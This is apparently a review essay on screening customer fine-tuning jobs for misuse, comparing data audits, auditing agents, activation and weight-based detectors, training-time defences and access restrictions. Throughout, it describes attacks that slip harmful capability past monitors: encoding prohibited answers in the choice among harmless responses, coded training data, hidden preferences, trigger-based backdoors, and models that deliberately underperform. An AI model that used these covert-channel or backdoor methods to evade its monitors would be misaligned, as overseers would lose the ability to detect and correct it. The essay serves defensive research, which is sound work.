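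*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also relies on reading the data, but uses it to forecast whether training will produce a given kind of misbehaviour. An AI auditor samples a dataset and describes its faults, a second step rates how coherently those faults push towards the misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model turns the rating into a probability. Given one case where the misbehaviour appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 65% for leading models asked directly for a forecast. However, the paper measured misbehaviour with a multiple-choice test. Removing the flagged examples from a real dataset usually improved results on that test, but had no clear benefit in open conversations.

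### The cost to honest customers

A security company that trains a model on vulnerable code has a fairly easy remedy, which is to state the purpose in each request, as in the educational version of Betley's data. This changes what the model learns as well as how the file looks to a reviewer, so it helps even if the provider can't verify the purpose. The provider should still test the model with the same framing, given the 7.1% in GPT-4.1.

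The risk from medical data depends on whether the answers are correct. Correct health advice caused no broad misalignment, so frank discussion of doses or overdoses should not be a problem. A clinic whose data contains many outdated answers could do real damage unintentionally, and would probably welcome a warning. But a provider would need medical knowledge to find subtle errors, and some flags would only reflect disagreement among doctors. If *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) is right that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment, then correct new guidelines might also cause it in a model that had learned the old ones.

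Fiction is the hardest case for persona-based screening. Several of the features that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues identified respond to fiction, including sarcasm and conflict between characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features in open models and found stories about villains and domination. A filter that measured these features directly would probably flag a novelist's file. The projection difference should do better because it subtracts the projection of the model's own response, which would also be villainous if the prompt asked for a villain's speech.

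The method would not clear every legitimate customer. Anthropic found that some romantic and sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, but did not report how many legitimate files the method would flag. Some of those flags may be correct, since training on high-scoring examples did strengthen the trait.

Anthropic also describes a way to train on the file instead of rejecting it. The provider adds the unwanted persona vector to the model's activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the data, and removes the vector afterwards. This limited the bad traits with little or no loss of general knowledge. But a method that stops the model from becoming cruel could also make its villains less convincing, which might dissatisfy a novelist.

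## Whether checking examples one at a time can ever be enough

By 2025 a small model could recognise the obedient persona that the tools of 2023 had missed. But Davies and colleagues argue that better reviewers can't close the remaining gaps in pointwise screening, which checks training examples or conversations one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, published their argument in February 2025.

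### The argument

It has four premises.

1. Providers permit some requests that contain harmful text, because the task itself is harmless. Classifying a violent passage is an example.
2. Such a request often has several acceptable answers that differ only in ways that don't matter, and the original model might give any of them.
3. Fine-tuning can give those differences a meaning, so that the choice of answer depends on information the model is supposed to withhold.
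4. A pointwise check has only one exchange to go on, so it must treat identical exchanges alike, whoever sent them.

Harmful information can therefore pass through exchanges that are each unobjectionable. The customer knows what the differences mean, but anyone else would see a series of ordinary answers.

A short calculation shows how firm the limit is. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer to a request with probability p, and that a fine-tuned model gives the same answer to convey something prohibited. Let c be the probability that a check flags this exchange. An honest customer's model produces the identical exchange with probability p, so the share h of honest answers to that request that the check flags must satisfy

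h ≥ p × c

If p is 1/4, a check that catches 90% of the hidden messages also flags at least 22.5% of honest answers to the same requests. No reviewer can do better, even one who knows what every answer secretly means, because the exchange with a hidden message and the honest exchange consist of the same words.

The claim that today's filters are poor is weaker, because a filter that misses openly harmful text can be replaced with a better one, and filters keep improving. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With one extra graphics processor, it reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6%. But those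 passages contained a harmful request or harmful help, so the higher detection rate is not evidence about exchanges in which neither the task nor the answer breaks a rule.

### The experiment

Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on two versions of such data, then tested it on new multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright infringement that broke OpenAI's rules. Two monitors, both running on OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, checked each exchange, one for violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour and the other for anything suspicious. For comparison, the researchers did the same with the two codes from Halawi and colleagues' earlier work on encoded data. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly without being blocked.

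| Training data | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-looking, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless-looking, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Character code | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Prose code | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

The monitors blocked between 65.6% and 76.9% of the encoded exchanges. They made little difference with the first harmless-looking version. The drop from 98.4% to 96.7% is consistent with a change in one answer on a test of 61 questions about explosives.

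The encoded attacks succeeded as often as they did partly because o1-mini was a weak monitor. The researchers expected a better monitor to flag nearly all of the encoded exchanges, and when they substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it could read both codes. Their own data, by contrast, contains no coded text. They attributed the few times it was blocked to mistakes by the monitor, which objected to harmful text in the request even though its instructions said not to flag anything for that reason alone.

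The model learned the task easily, and the researchers suggest that it was already computing the right answer internally, so training only had to change how it output that answer. If they are right, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would have none to reveal, however a customer fine-tuned it.

### Banning harmful text from requests

An obvious defence against the monitor's mistake is for the provider to reject any request that contains harmful text, even if the task is harmless. The premise that such requests are allowed would then no longer hold.

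Davies and colleagues anticipated part of this. They built two variants for a provider that bans harmful text from training data but is more lenient about later conversations. The models trained only on harmless general-knowledge questions, and what they learned carried over to the prohibited ones. With no monitor, the first variant answered 96.7% of the explosives questions and 69.2% of the copyright questions correctly, and no monitor blocked it when monitors were used. The second scored 98.4% and 79.5%, falling to 78.7% and 71.8% with both monitors. The first variant's training answers were no longer ones the original model was likely to give, so a check for untypical answers could have detected them, but the second variant's training data was both harmless and typical.

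In both variants, harmful text still appears in the conversations, because the prohibited question has to reach the model. A ban that also covered live requests would stop it. A customer who disguised the question to get round the ban would again be relying on concealed content, which monitors can learn to notice.

A complete ban would mainly burden customers whose work involves harmful text, such as content moderators and translators. It would barely affect a retailer that sorts complaints. A provider could therefore apply the ban to fine-tuned models by default and grant exceptions to customers who explain why they need one. Pointwise checks would still be insufficient for the exempted customers, but the provider would have far fewer accounts to watch closely.

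### Multiple choice, a few bits at a time

The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, which is a serious limitation. Choosing among four options conveys at most two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2). A page of English has roughly 3,000 characters, and a common estimate is that each carries about one bit, given how predictable the language is. A page of instructions would therefore take around 1,500 answers to convey, even with ideal compression. A person seeking dangerous help usually wants an explanation, and would also have to write good answer options before the model could choose among them.

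Davies and colleagues reply that the same principle applies to any harmful information, because a long answer is only a longer series of bits. They sketch a way for a model to build up a free-form answer over many exchanges, but they did not test it, and they warn that it might make the model less capable. The argument that information can get through is sound, but the evidence that a useful amount can get through is limited to short answers. A few bits might still help someone who had narrowed a problem to a handful of possibilities.

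The original experiment also assumed that the customer already had similar prohibited questions with known answers to train on. The variants that use general-knowledge questions largely avoid that limitation.

The researchers don't consider this the most practical attack and don't think publishing it raises the risk in the short term. They published it to keep providers from relying on a defence with a known limit. Their assessment seems fair, since a malicious customer in 2025 had easier options, several of which earlier sections describe. A provider should deal with those first.

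### Comparing examples with one another

The conference version of *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) is narrower than the first version, whose title referred to defending fine-tuning services in general. It urges researchers to work on "multi-point" defences. Its argument doesn't cover checks that compare examples, examine the trained model or follow an account over time.

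Comparing examples helps because a run of coincidences is much less likely than a single one. If an honest model's answer fits a hidden code with probability 1/4, one fitting answer is weak evidence, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million times (0.25¹⁰). Even a provider that tried a thousand possible codes would find a false match in only about 0.1% of honest sets of ten. The difficulty is thinking of the right code to try, since answers can vary in wording, order, length or punctuation, and any of these could carry the meaning.

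In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the provider knows the code. They reconstructed both kinds of data using harmless questions and gave GPT-5 a full description of the method. For each kind, GPT-5 removed all 1,035 examples that carried a hidden meaning and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

This result doesn't refute the inequality, even though GPT-5 judged each example separately. The ordinary examples were plain multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart by the form of the request. The inequality concerns honest customers who send the same kind of request as the attacker, and the test included none. If a quarter of their answers fitted the code by chance, GPT-5 would have had to flag at least that quarter to catch all the malicious examples. The result is still useful to a provider, which can block a known form of request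 if hardly any honest customers use it.

*Phantom Transfer* found that data designed to give a model a hidden preference, such as for a politician, still did so despite 11 defences applied to the data, including some that compared many examples. The researchers don't know which features of the text carry the preference, so a provider wouldn't know what to compare. They tested preferences, not willingness to answer harmful requests. The effect depended on the share of such examples in the file, whereas the effect of the triggers that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number of examples. Adding clean data may therefore protect better against hidden preferences than against those triggers.

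A customer can also make a pattern harder to spot by using several interchangeable phrasings for each hidden meaning, so that a small random sample of the data looks less suspicious. Davies and colleagues showed that a model can learn these phrasings with little loss of accuracy, but they tested this only briefly and didn't try it against a working multi-example detector.

### Examining the trained model

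A provider that has the finished model can look for hidden meaning without guessing the code. It can send the same request many times and see whether the wording of the answer varies. If A stands for the wording and X for the request, the information that the wording carries about the request is

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

H(A) measures how much the wording varies across all requests, and H(A | X) measures how much it varies when the request stays the same. Both are in bits. The table compares three idealised models that can choose among four equally good wordings.

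| Model | Variation across requests | Variation on repeats | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which chooses at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Fine-tuned to one house style | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fine-tuned to convey a hidden choice | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Adding interchangeable phrasings wouldn't defeat this measure, because the added phrasings raise both kinds of variation equally and the difference stays at two bits. However, the provider would need many more repeats to measure that difference.

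In practice, it is hard to decide which variation ought to be meaningless. A complaints classifier should give different answers to different complaints, so the provider would first have to group answers that mean the same thing and then measure only the variation within each group. Honest variation can also depend on the request, for example when a model answers formal messages more formally, so the comparison should include the original model. Davies and colleagues did not test a check of this kind, so its false positive rate is unknown.

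A monitor that reads activations may be able to tell apart two exchanges with identical words, because they can come from models in different internal states. But if the original model also works out the prohibited answer before giving a harmless reply, a probe that detects only the hidden answer would flag honest exchanges too. It would have to detect that the answer had influenced the wording. Davies and colleagues list activation probes among the defences that others should test.

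Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on eight attacks, none of which used harmless-looking data of this kind. The agent looks for harmful replies, but here each reply would look harmless, so the agent would need to be told to compare replies with each other.

### Following an account over time

Harm can also be spread across harmless pieces outside fine-tuning. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or committing fraud by generating fake clicks on advertisements, and you can't tell which from a single click. Anthropic responded by summarising individual interactions and then looking for patterns across the summaries.

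Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a task helps someone who misuses an ordinary model. They tried two harmful tasks on nine models. The average success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a separate session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for some models, including GPT-5.4.

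Their detector keeps a list of the components that each user has obtained, such as a fake login page or code for sending email, and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known attack. Harmless sessions in between don't hide an attack, because the list never shrinks. For the same reason, a security firm that has been a customer for years might eventually trigger a false alarm.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) stored up to thirty of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. Users who mixed in many harmless requests could still drive up false alarms.

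The two designs would probably give different results against a fine-tuned model that hides information in its choice of answer. A list of harmful components would stay empty, because no answer contains one. A store of suspicious requests would soon fill with prohibited questions, which are still in the text. The same would happen with a content moderator's requests, so a person would have to check what the account was for.

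Both studies assume that the provider can trace requests to one user, but a determined person could open several accounts. With fine-tuning, the provider can still group requests by the model they go to, whoever sends them. To spread requests over several fine-tuned models, a customer would have to repeat the training job, and the provider could then compare the uploads.

### The cost of looking wider

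Looking at more than one example at a time needn't be expensive. Egler and colleagues estimate that a basic audit, in which the agent reads examples and questions both models, took several minutes and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in their study cost $120. Running benchmarks and summarising the whole file cost more. Brown and colleagues' method requires storing only a few requests per user and making one extra call to a model.

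False alarms and loss of privacy may be bigger problems than the computing required. Davies and colleagues describe their result as an example of a diffuse threat, in which many actions that are acceptable on their own add up to an unacceptable outcome. They warn that detecting such threats takes expensive auditing and tends to raise false alarms, which favours the attacker. A provider would also need longer to explain a pattern across a thousand exchanges to a wrongly accused customer than to explain one harmful sentence.

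To monitor an account over time, a provider has to keep records of its conversations, or at least summaries, long enough to connect them. That conflicts with privacy terms, such as Microsoft's and Google's, that attract some business customers. A provider could keep long-term records only for fine-tuned models that may receive harmful text, where checking examples one at a time is weakest, and tell the customers using those models about the monitoring before they upload anything.

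## What a provider can screen for, and how well it works

A provider can check the data, the training run, the finished model and its conversations, but researchers have studied some of these checks far more than others. The table shows how well six checks work against each variant. "Works" means the check caught the variant or greatly reduced its effect in a published experiment, and "fails" means the check mostly missed it in experiments. "Mixed" means the result depended on the tool, the model or the version of the attack. An audit may include comparing the model before and after training. A tailored test adds the fine-tuning job's own prompts, formats, codes and languages to the standard harmful requests.

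| Variant | Content filter | Dataset-level audit | Training-time protection | Standard safety test | Tailored safety test | Conversation monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-harm data | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Untested |
| Identity-shifting data | Mixed | Works | Works | Mixed | Works | Untested |
| Ordinary data | Fails | Mixed | Works | Mixed | Works | Untested |
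| Selected benign data | Fails | Mixed | Mixed | Works | Works | Untested |
| Concealed content, encoded | Fails | Works | Untested | Fails | Works | Works |
| Concealed content, embedded or diluted | Mixed | Works | Mixed | Works | Works | Untested |
| Data with a trigger | Fails | Mixed | Mixed | Fails | Works | Untested |
| Mildly bad data | Fails | Works | Works | Mixed | Works | Untested |
| Meaningless data from a misaligned model | Fails | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
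| Hidden meaning in the choice of harmless answers | Fails | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails |

A check can work in this sense and still be too inaccurate to use alone, because many of the experiments included few or no files from honest customers. Success in one row is also weak evidence of success in the next. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

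The tailored safety test has the best record, so a provider that can add only one check to its content filter should probably choose it. Conversation monitoring has the largest gap in evidence, because researchers seldom ran a live filter on the fine-tuned models or counted the ordinary conversations it would interrupt. There is still reason to expect a live filter to catch plainly harmful answers, since it would do much the same job as the judge model that scored answers afterward in most of the experiments.

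### The auditing agent's full results

Egler and colleagues ran the broadest test of an audit. Their individual cases are impressive, such as one in which an agent learned a code from the training data and then used it to question the model, but the overall detection rates are more modest.

OpenAI models were fine-tuned on eight attack datasets and five benign ones. Two of the attack datasets used the obedient persona, once alone and once as 1% of a larger file. Two used encoded text, and two used insecure code, one with a trigger and one without. The other two used a harmful answer format and number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The benign datasets were Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure code.

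The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, question both models, and run 330 harmful requests either unchanged or adapted to the suspected attack. It could also write Python code, mostly to encode and decode messages. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. For each set of tools, the researchers audited every job 20 times independently, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs. The table shows the share of attack audits that scored above the threshold for a given false positive rate.

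| Tools | Detected with no false alarms | At a 1% false positive rate | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
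| Data, questions, file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted requests, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that can only question the models detects almost no attacks, because it doesn't know which persona, cue or code to try. It can use the training data to work out where to look. With access to every tool, the agent detected the attack in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%), the best result the researchers report.

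The row above that result suggests that the 1% column is unreliable. Without Python, the same tools detected only 4.2% of attacks, but at a 5% false positive rate the two sets performed almost equally, so Python probably doesn't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that 1% of 100 benign audits is a single audit, so one or two benign jobs with very high scores can raise the threshold enough to miss nearly every attack. The 5% column is more stable. Every set of tools that combined the data, questions and harmful requests detected between 57% and 61% of attacks at that rate, and adapting the requests made no clear difference.

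With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught every kind of attack at least once in 20 audits, but some far more easily than others:

- **Insecure code with a trigger** received some of the highest average risk scores. The researchers suspect that Sonnet 4 had read about "sleeper agents" during its own training, so a less famous kind of trigger might not fare so badly.
- **The codes** were hard to recognise from a few examples, and the prose code was the harder of the two to detect.
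- **The diluted persona** mostly escaped until the agent had a summary of the whole file.
- **The number sequences** had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did catch them, it had often guessed wrongly that the instruction to reply only with numbers was a way round refusals, tried it on a harmful request, and got a harmful answer.

Auditing the same job several times improved detection. In one version, ten agents with only the data and questions each audited the job, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. This raised detection with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. At about $1 per basic audit, ten audits and a review would cost somewhat more than $10, roughly a tenth of the price of the average job. The researchers give no price for the full set of tools that reached 56.2%.

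The choice of auditing model mattered less than one might expect. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but rarely drew out the harmful behaviour. Today's models would probably read codes and long files better than any of these, but it is less certain that they would raise fewer false alarms, since Sonnet 4 was the best of the three at finding attacks and also the most likely to suspect benign jobs.

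### Why the agent suspected honest jobs

Some of the high scores for benign jobs were justified, as with the Kashmiri model that occasionally stopped refusing. Others arose because the agent misread the customer's purpose. It treated the protein data as false medical information and the educational code as a possible source of exploits.

Better tools have both eased and worsened this problem. An agent that can tailor its requests finds small losses of safety that a fixed test would miss, even in benign jobs. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can also get harmful answers out of a model that nobody has tampered with. A provider should therefore count a harmful answer as evidence against a job only if the original model refuses the same request under the same prompt, preferably several times. That rule would remove alarms about weaknesses the model already had, but not the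 alarms about proteins, which the agent raised because of the subject matter.

### Ten hostile jobs in ten thousand

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are hostile. Only providers could know the real proportion, so this is an illustration. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of hostile jobs, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

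The audit would catch about 6 of the 10 hostile jobs and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones, so roughly one flag in nineteen would be correct. At the threshold with a 5% false positive rate, it would still catch 6 hostile jobs but would flag 500 honest ones.

These figures also assume that the 1% false-alarm rate is right. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or 3 to 540 wrongly flagged jobs in every 10,000. But the audits weren't independent, because they covered only five benign jobs, each audited 20 times. If a provider drew five honest jobs at random and none raised an alarm, as many as 45% of its honest jobs might still do so (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five jobs weren't a random sample either. They deliberately included difficult cases, so a typical retailer's file might raise fewer false alarms.

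The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half of all alarms to be correct. To establish a rate that low, a provider would need to audit about 5,300 benign jobs without a false alarm. A provider has enough real customers' files to do this, unlike outside researchers.

Until then, an alarm should lead to a review, not an automatic rejection. About 105 reviews for every 10,000 jobs is manageable, especially as the agent supplies the requests and answers that triggered the alarm. Missed jobs are a harder problem. If each of three different hostile uploads has a 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one gets through is 82% (1 − 0.562³). Blocking only the failing job leaves the customer free to try again, so the provider should review the whole account after a confirmed detection.

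### Detecting contamination from hidden states

An audit by an agent depends on the agent asking the right question. A newer approach looks for changes inside the model, without generating any answers. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a method with four steps:

1. Once for each base model, the provider trains a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that separates activations into individual features.
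2. It gives the original and fine-tuned models the same 10 to 30 prompts and records their activations at a middle layer, after the last token of each prompt.
3. It subtracts one set of activations from the other, passes the difference through the autoencoder, and removes features that mostly reflect style and formatting.
4. It squares the length of what remains and averages the result over the prompts. A score well above that of benign fine-tuned models raises an alarm.

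In symbols, if Δh(x) is the difference in activations on prompt x and F stands for the filtering in the third step, the score for that prompt is

S(x) = ‖F(Δh(x))‖²

The method needs no labelled examples of harm, but the last step does need some jobs that the provider knows to be benign.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into benign medical data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. AUROC is the probability that a contaminated model scores higher than a clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination level from 1% to 20%, while a method that searched the model's exaggerated outputs for harm found nothing below 7.5%. At 5% contamination, CANARY's AUROC was at least 0.95 on three of four model families and about 0.82 on the fourth.

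The score was still 1.000 when the harmful advice was written in bland clinical language, so the method doesn't depend on an alarming tone. Training on a benign legal persona gave a score of about 0.5, as it should if the persona did no harm. The paper does not test harmless content that has a harmful effect, such as an obedient persona, selected harmless examples or ordinary data that weakens refusals.

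There are also reasons to doubt the perfect scores. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. It hardly grew with twenty times as much harmful data, although Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount relies on the score rising in proportion to the amount of harmful data. Something else may be separating the two groups. The suggested alarm threshold, two standard deviations above the clean average, would also flag up to 2.5% of benign jobs.

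Low-rank training reduced CANARY's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this a self-defeating way to evade detection, because low-rank training also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. Earlier results don't support that claim, since LoRA, the usual low-rank method, did not reliably stop models from losing their refusals.

CANARY did worse in a later replication. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and got average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.73. They used LoRA, which probably explains part of the drop. If the scores of clean and contaminated models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only about 6% of contaminated models at a 1% false positive rate.

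### Comparing weights, and asking the model

Bao and colleagues propose a check called TRACE that uses only the change in the weights. The provider first trains reference models on harmful answers, refusals and harmless tasks. It then finds the mixture of these reference changes that best fits the customer's model. If the best fit uses an amount γ_H of the harmful reference and γ_N of the harmless one, the score is

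s = γ_H / (γ_H + γ_N)

A fit with 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one would score 0.25. The most convincing test used pairs of models trained on identical harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.988, so it was detecting what the model had learned to do, not just the subject of the data. The score also rose with the attack success rate (correlations of 0.72 to 0.93).

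On models with a trigger, however, TRACE scored 0.232, which is worse than guessing. The score rose to 0.721 after the researchers added reference models trained on the same kind of trigger attack. The method detects kinds of harm that have already been trained into a reference model. Its near-perfect results are for openly harmful data, which a decent filter would catch before training.

One of the newer methods does have results on concealed content. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. A provider could attach the add-on to a customer's model and ask what the model has learned.

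The researchers tested the add-on on nine models that answered harmful requests in code and behaved normally otherwise. Nothing in the add-on's training resembled a code. In 57.8% of runs, one of its five best guesses correctly said that the model would answer harmful requests. It succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. Its guesses never mentioned the code, but a provider can decide to withhold a model without that detail.

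Allowing five guesses makes success easier, and the experiment included no benign jobs. A related test suggests that false reports could be common. The add-on produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that were deliberately underperforming, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other faults. An auditing agent could usefully follow up such a report, but it is poor grounds for rejecting a job.

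### Weakening harmful gradients during training

Training-time protection avoids the base-rate problem because the provider applies it to every fine-tuning job without deciding who is hostile. Its usefulness then depends on how much it harms the 9,990 honest customers' jobs.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, protect the model in two stages. The first is part of the provider's own safety alignment. Besides teaching refusals, it trains the model so that small changes to the weights do little to make harmful answers more likely. If L(θ) is the loss on harmful answers, the quantity to reduce is

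L(θ) − min L(φ), over all weights φ within a small distance of θ

When this is close to zero, the first steps of harmful training gain almost nothing. The first stage also simulates a harmful step and trains the slightly damaged model to keep refusing.

The second stage operates during the customer's job. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the uploaded answer a with that of a stock refusal:

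r = log [p(a | s, u; θ) / p(refusal | s, u; θ)]

Each example's weight in training is then its eʳ divided by the total for the batch. Suppose a batch has three harmless examples with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −3. Each would count for 25% in ordinary training, but here the harmless ones count for about 33% each and the harmful one for about 0.2%. The provider recalculates these weights at every step as the model changes.

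The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with harmful examples mixed in, usually making up a fifth of the data. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model judged harmful. Booster is an earlier defence that also prepares the model before fine-tuning, and Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
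|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| News categories | 34.6% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 1.2% |
| School maths | 23.9% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 11.4% | 36.9% | 24.2% |

On the three narrow tasks, Antibody removed nearly all of the damage and slightly improved accuracy. It did much worse on general instructions, where Lisa left less than half as many harmful answers as Antibody did. That result comes from a single run, but general instruction data also weakened refusals most often when no harmful examples had been added.

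The only test on entirely harmless data used school maths. Harmful answers fell from 2.05% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95%, the same rate as with Lisa. This is encouraging, but a provider can learn little from it because the maths data did hardly any damage even with ordinary fine-tuning.

The second stage is unlikely to help against selected benign data. Its weights depend on whether the model would rather refuse, and the model has no wish to refuse a request for a list or a unit conversion, so such examples would keep their full weight. The first stage might help. By the influence formula for harmless examples, one small step on an example z can reduce the loss on a harmful answer by at most

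η ‖g(z)‖ ‖g_harm‖

A model with a small g_harm should therefore resist any upload at first, even one that looks benign. Nguyen and colleagues set out to make harmful gradients smaller at the start of fine-tuning, and their measurements show that they did. But the limit holds only for one small step, and training can still make refusals less likely. Whether the model would resist a full fine-tuning run would have to be tested.

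The weighting could also work against some honest customers. If the model tends to refuse a pharmacy's harmless questions, the pharmacy's file would contain examples with low values of r, and Antibody would give less weight to the examples the model most needs to learn. Tests of these defences should include such a file, since the result would count as a success if judged by the harmful score alone.

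Antibody requires considerable extra computing. The first stage took 5.8 hours instead of one, though a provider does this only once for each base model. Each fine-tuning job then took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, about 77% longer. The protection also began to fail at a learning rate ten times that of the main experiments, so it works best if the provider caps the learning rate customers can choose.

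For concealed content, the Dual-Reference method of An and colleagues is more precise than Antibody because it gives less weight to individual words rather than whole examples. Antibody would have to give a single weight to a long, mostly harmless example, and nobody has tested how well that works. With either defence, the provider still needs to test the finished model.

### Restricting who can fine-tune, and how

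A provider can also reduce the number of risky jobs it receives. There is little direct evidence on these restrictions, but the attack experiments suggest how each would perform.

**Verifying customers' identities** makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. It would also let a provider concentrate its audits on unverified customers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs come from unverified customers and that these include nine of the ten hostile ones. Auditing only those jobs would catch about five hostile jobs and wrongly flag ten honest ones, so one alarm in three would be correct instead of one in nineteen. This benefit depends entirely on the assumption that hostile customers avoid verification. Identity checks also do nothing to prevent accidental damage by honest customers, and they deter students and small firms more than large companies.

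**Minimum file sizes.** A larger minimum would stop somebody from uploading only ten persona examples. It wouldn't stop them from uploading the same ten in a file of 1,000, which Egler and colleagues confirmed still produced a harmful model. An attacker can pad a file with public data in minutes, but an honest customer with fifty carefully written examples may have no more to add. Padding could even help an attacker, because it would weaken the TRACE detector's signal more than the attack. Bao and colleagues found that TRACE responds mainly to the share of harmful examples in the file, while the number of harmful examples largely determines whether a trigger works.

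**Limiting the training options** is the restriction with the best support. In earlier experiments, capping the learning rate and the number of passes and setting a minimum batch size reduced several kinds of damage. Most customers would not notice sensible limits. A provider could also reserve riskier training methods for customers it knows. Preference training is an obvious candidate, because the language models that Yoon and colleagues tried as auditors almost never recognised attacks that used harmless preference pairs. But some legitimate projects need preference training, so the provider should offer a way to apply for it.

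The most drastic option is to end self-serve fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing for new jobs in January 2027. This removes the risk from new uploads, though existing fine-tuned models will still need monitoring. Safety may not be the motive, since Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning. If a customer can get the same house style from a prompt, the weights don't change and the model keeps its safety training.

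When a provider closes its fine-tuning service, some customers lose something they paid to build on. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer complained that the decision hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI. Some of these customers will move to open-weight models, where no provider screens the data or tests the result. Closing the service protects the provider's own models, but its effect on total misuse depends on how capable the alternatives are. Offering fine-tuning only with staff involvement would be a compromise for hospitals or banks, but probably too expensive for a small shop.

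### Privacy and the treatment of honest customers

The more closely a provider examines a job, the more confidential material it reads. A law firm's upload may contain its clients' letters, and an auditing agent would read some or all of them. If the agent ran on another company's model, as the one in the study of OpenAI jobs ran on Claude, the letters would also go to that company. A provider could avoid sharing them by using its own model as the auditor.

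Checks on the finished model are less intrusive. CANARY uses the provider's own prompts, TRACE uses only weights, and a standard safety test doesn't require the uploaded file. For customers with strict privacy terms, a provider could run these checks first and open the file only if one of them flagged a problem. However, a standard test misses codes and triggers, and TRACE has also done badly on triggers. Software could extract the system prompts and formats from the file for a tailored test without showing the rest to a person, which would preserve much of the privacy benefit.

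Honest customers also need to know what will happen after an alarm. If the damage was accidental, the provider can retrain the model with gentler settings or added refusals and test it again, often without asking the customer to change anything. If a file looks suspicious, a short delay for human review does much less harm than a rejection that names only a category. The reviewer should see the request that caused concern and both models' answers, so the provider has to keep at least these, under the same privacy terms as the upload.

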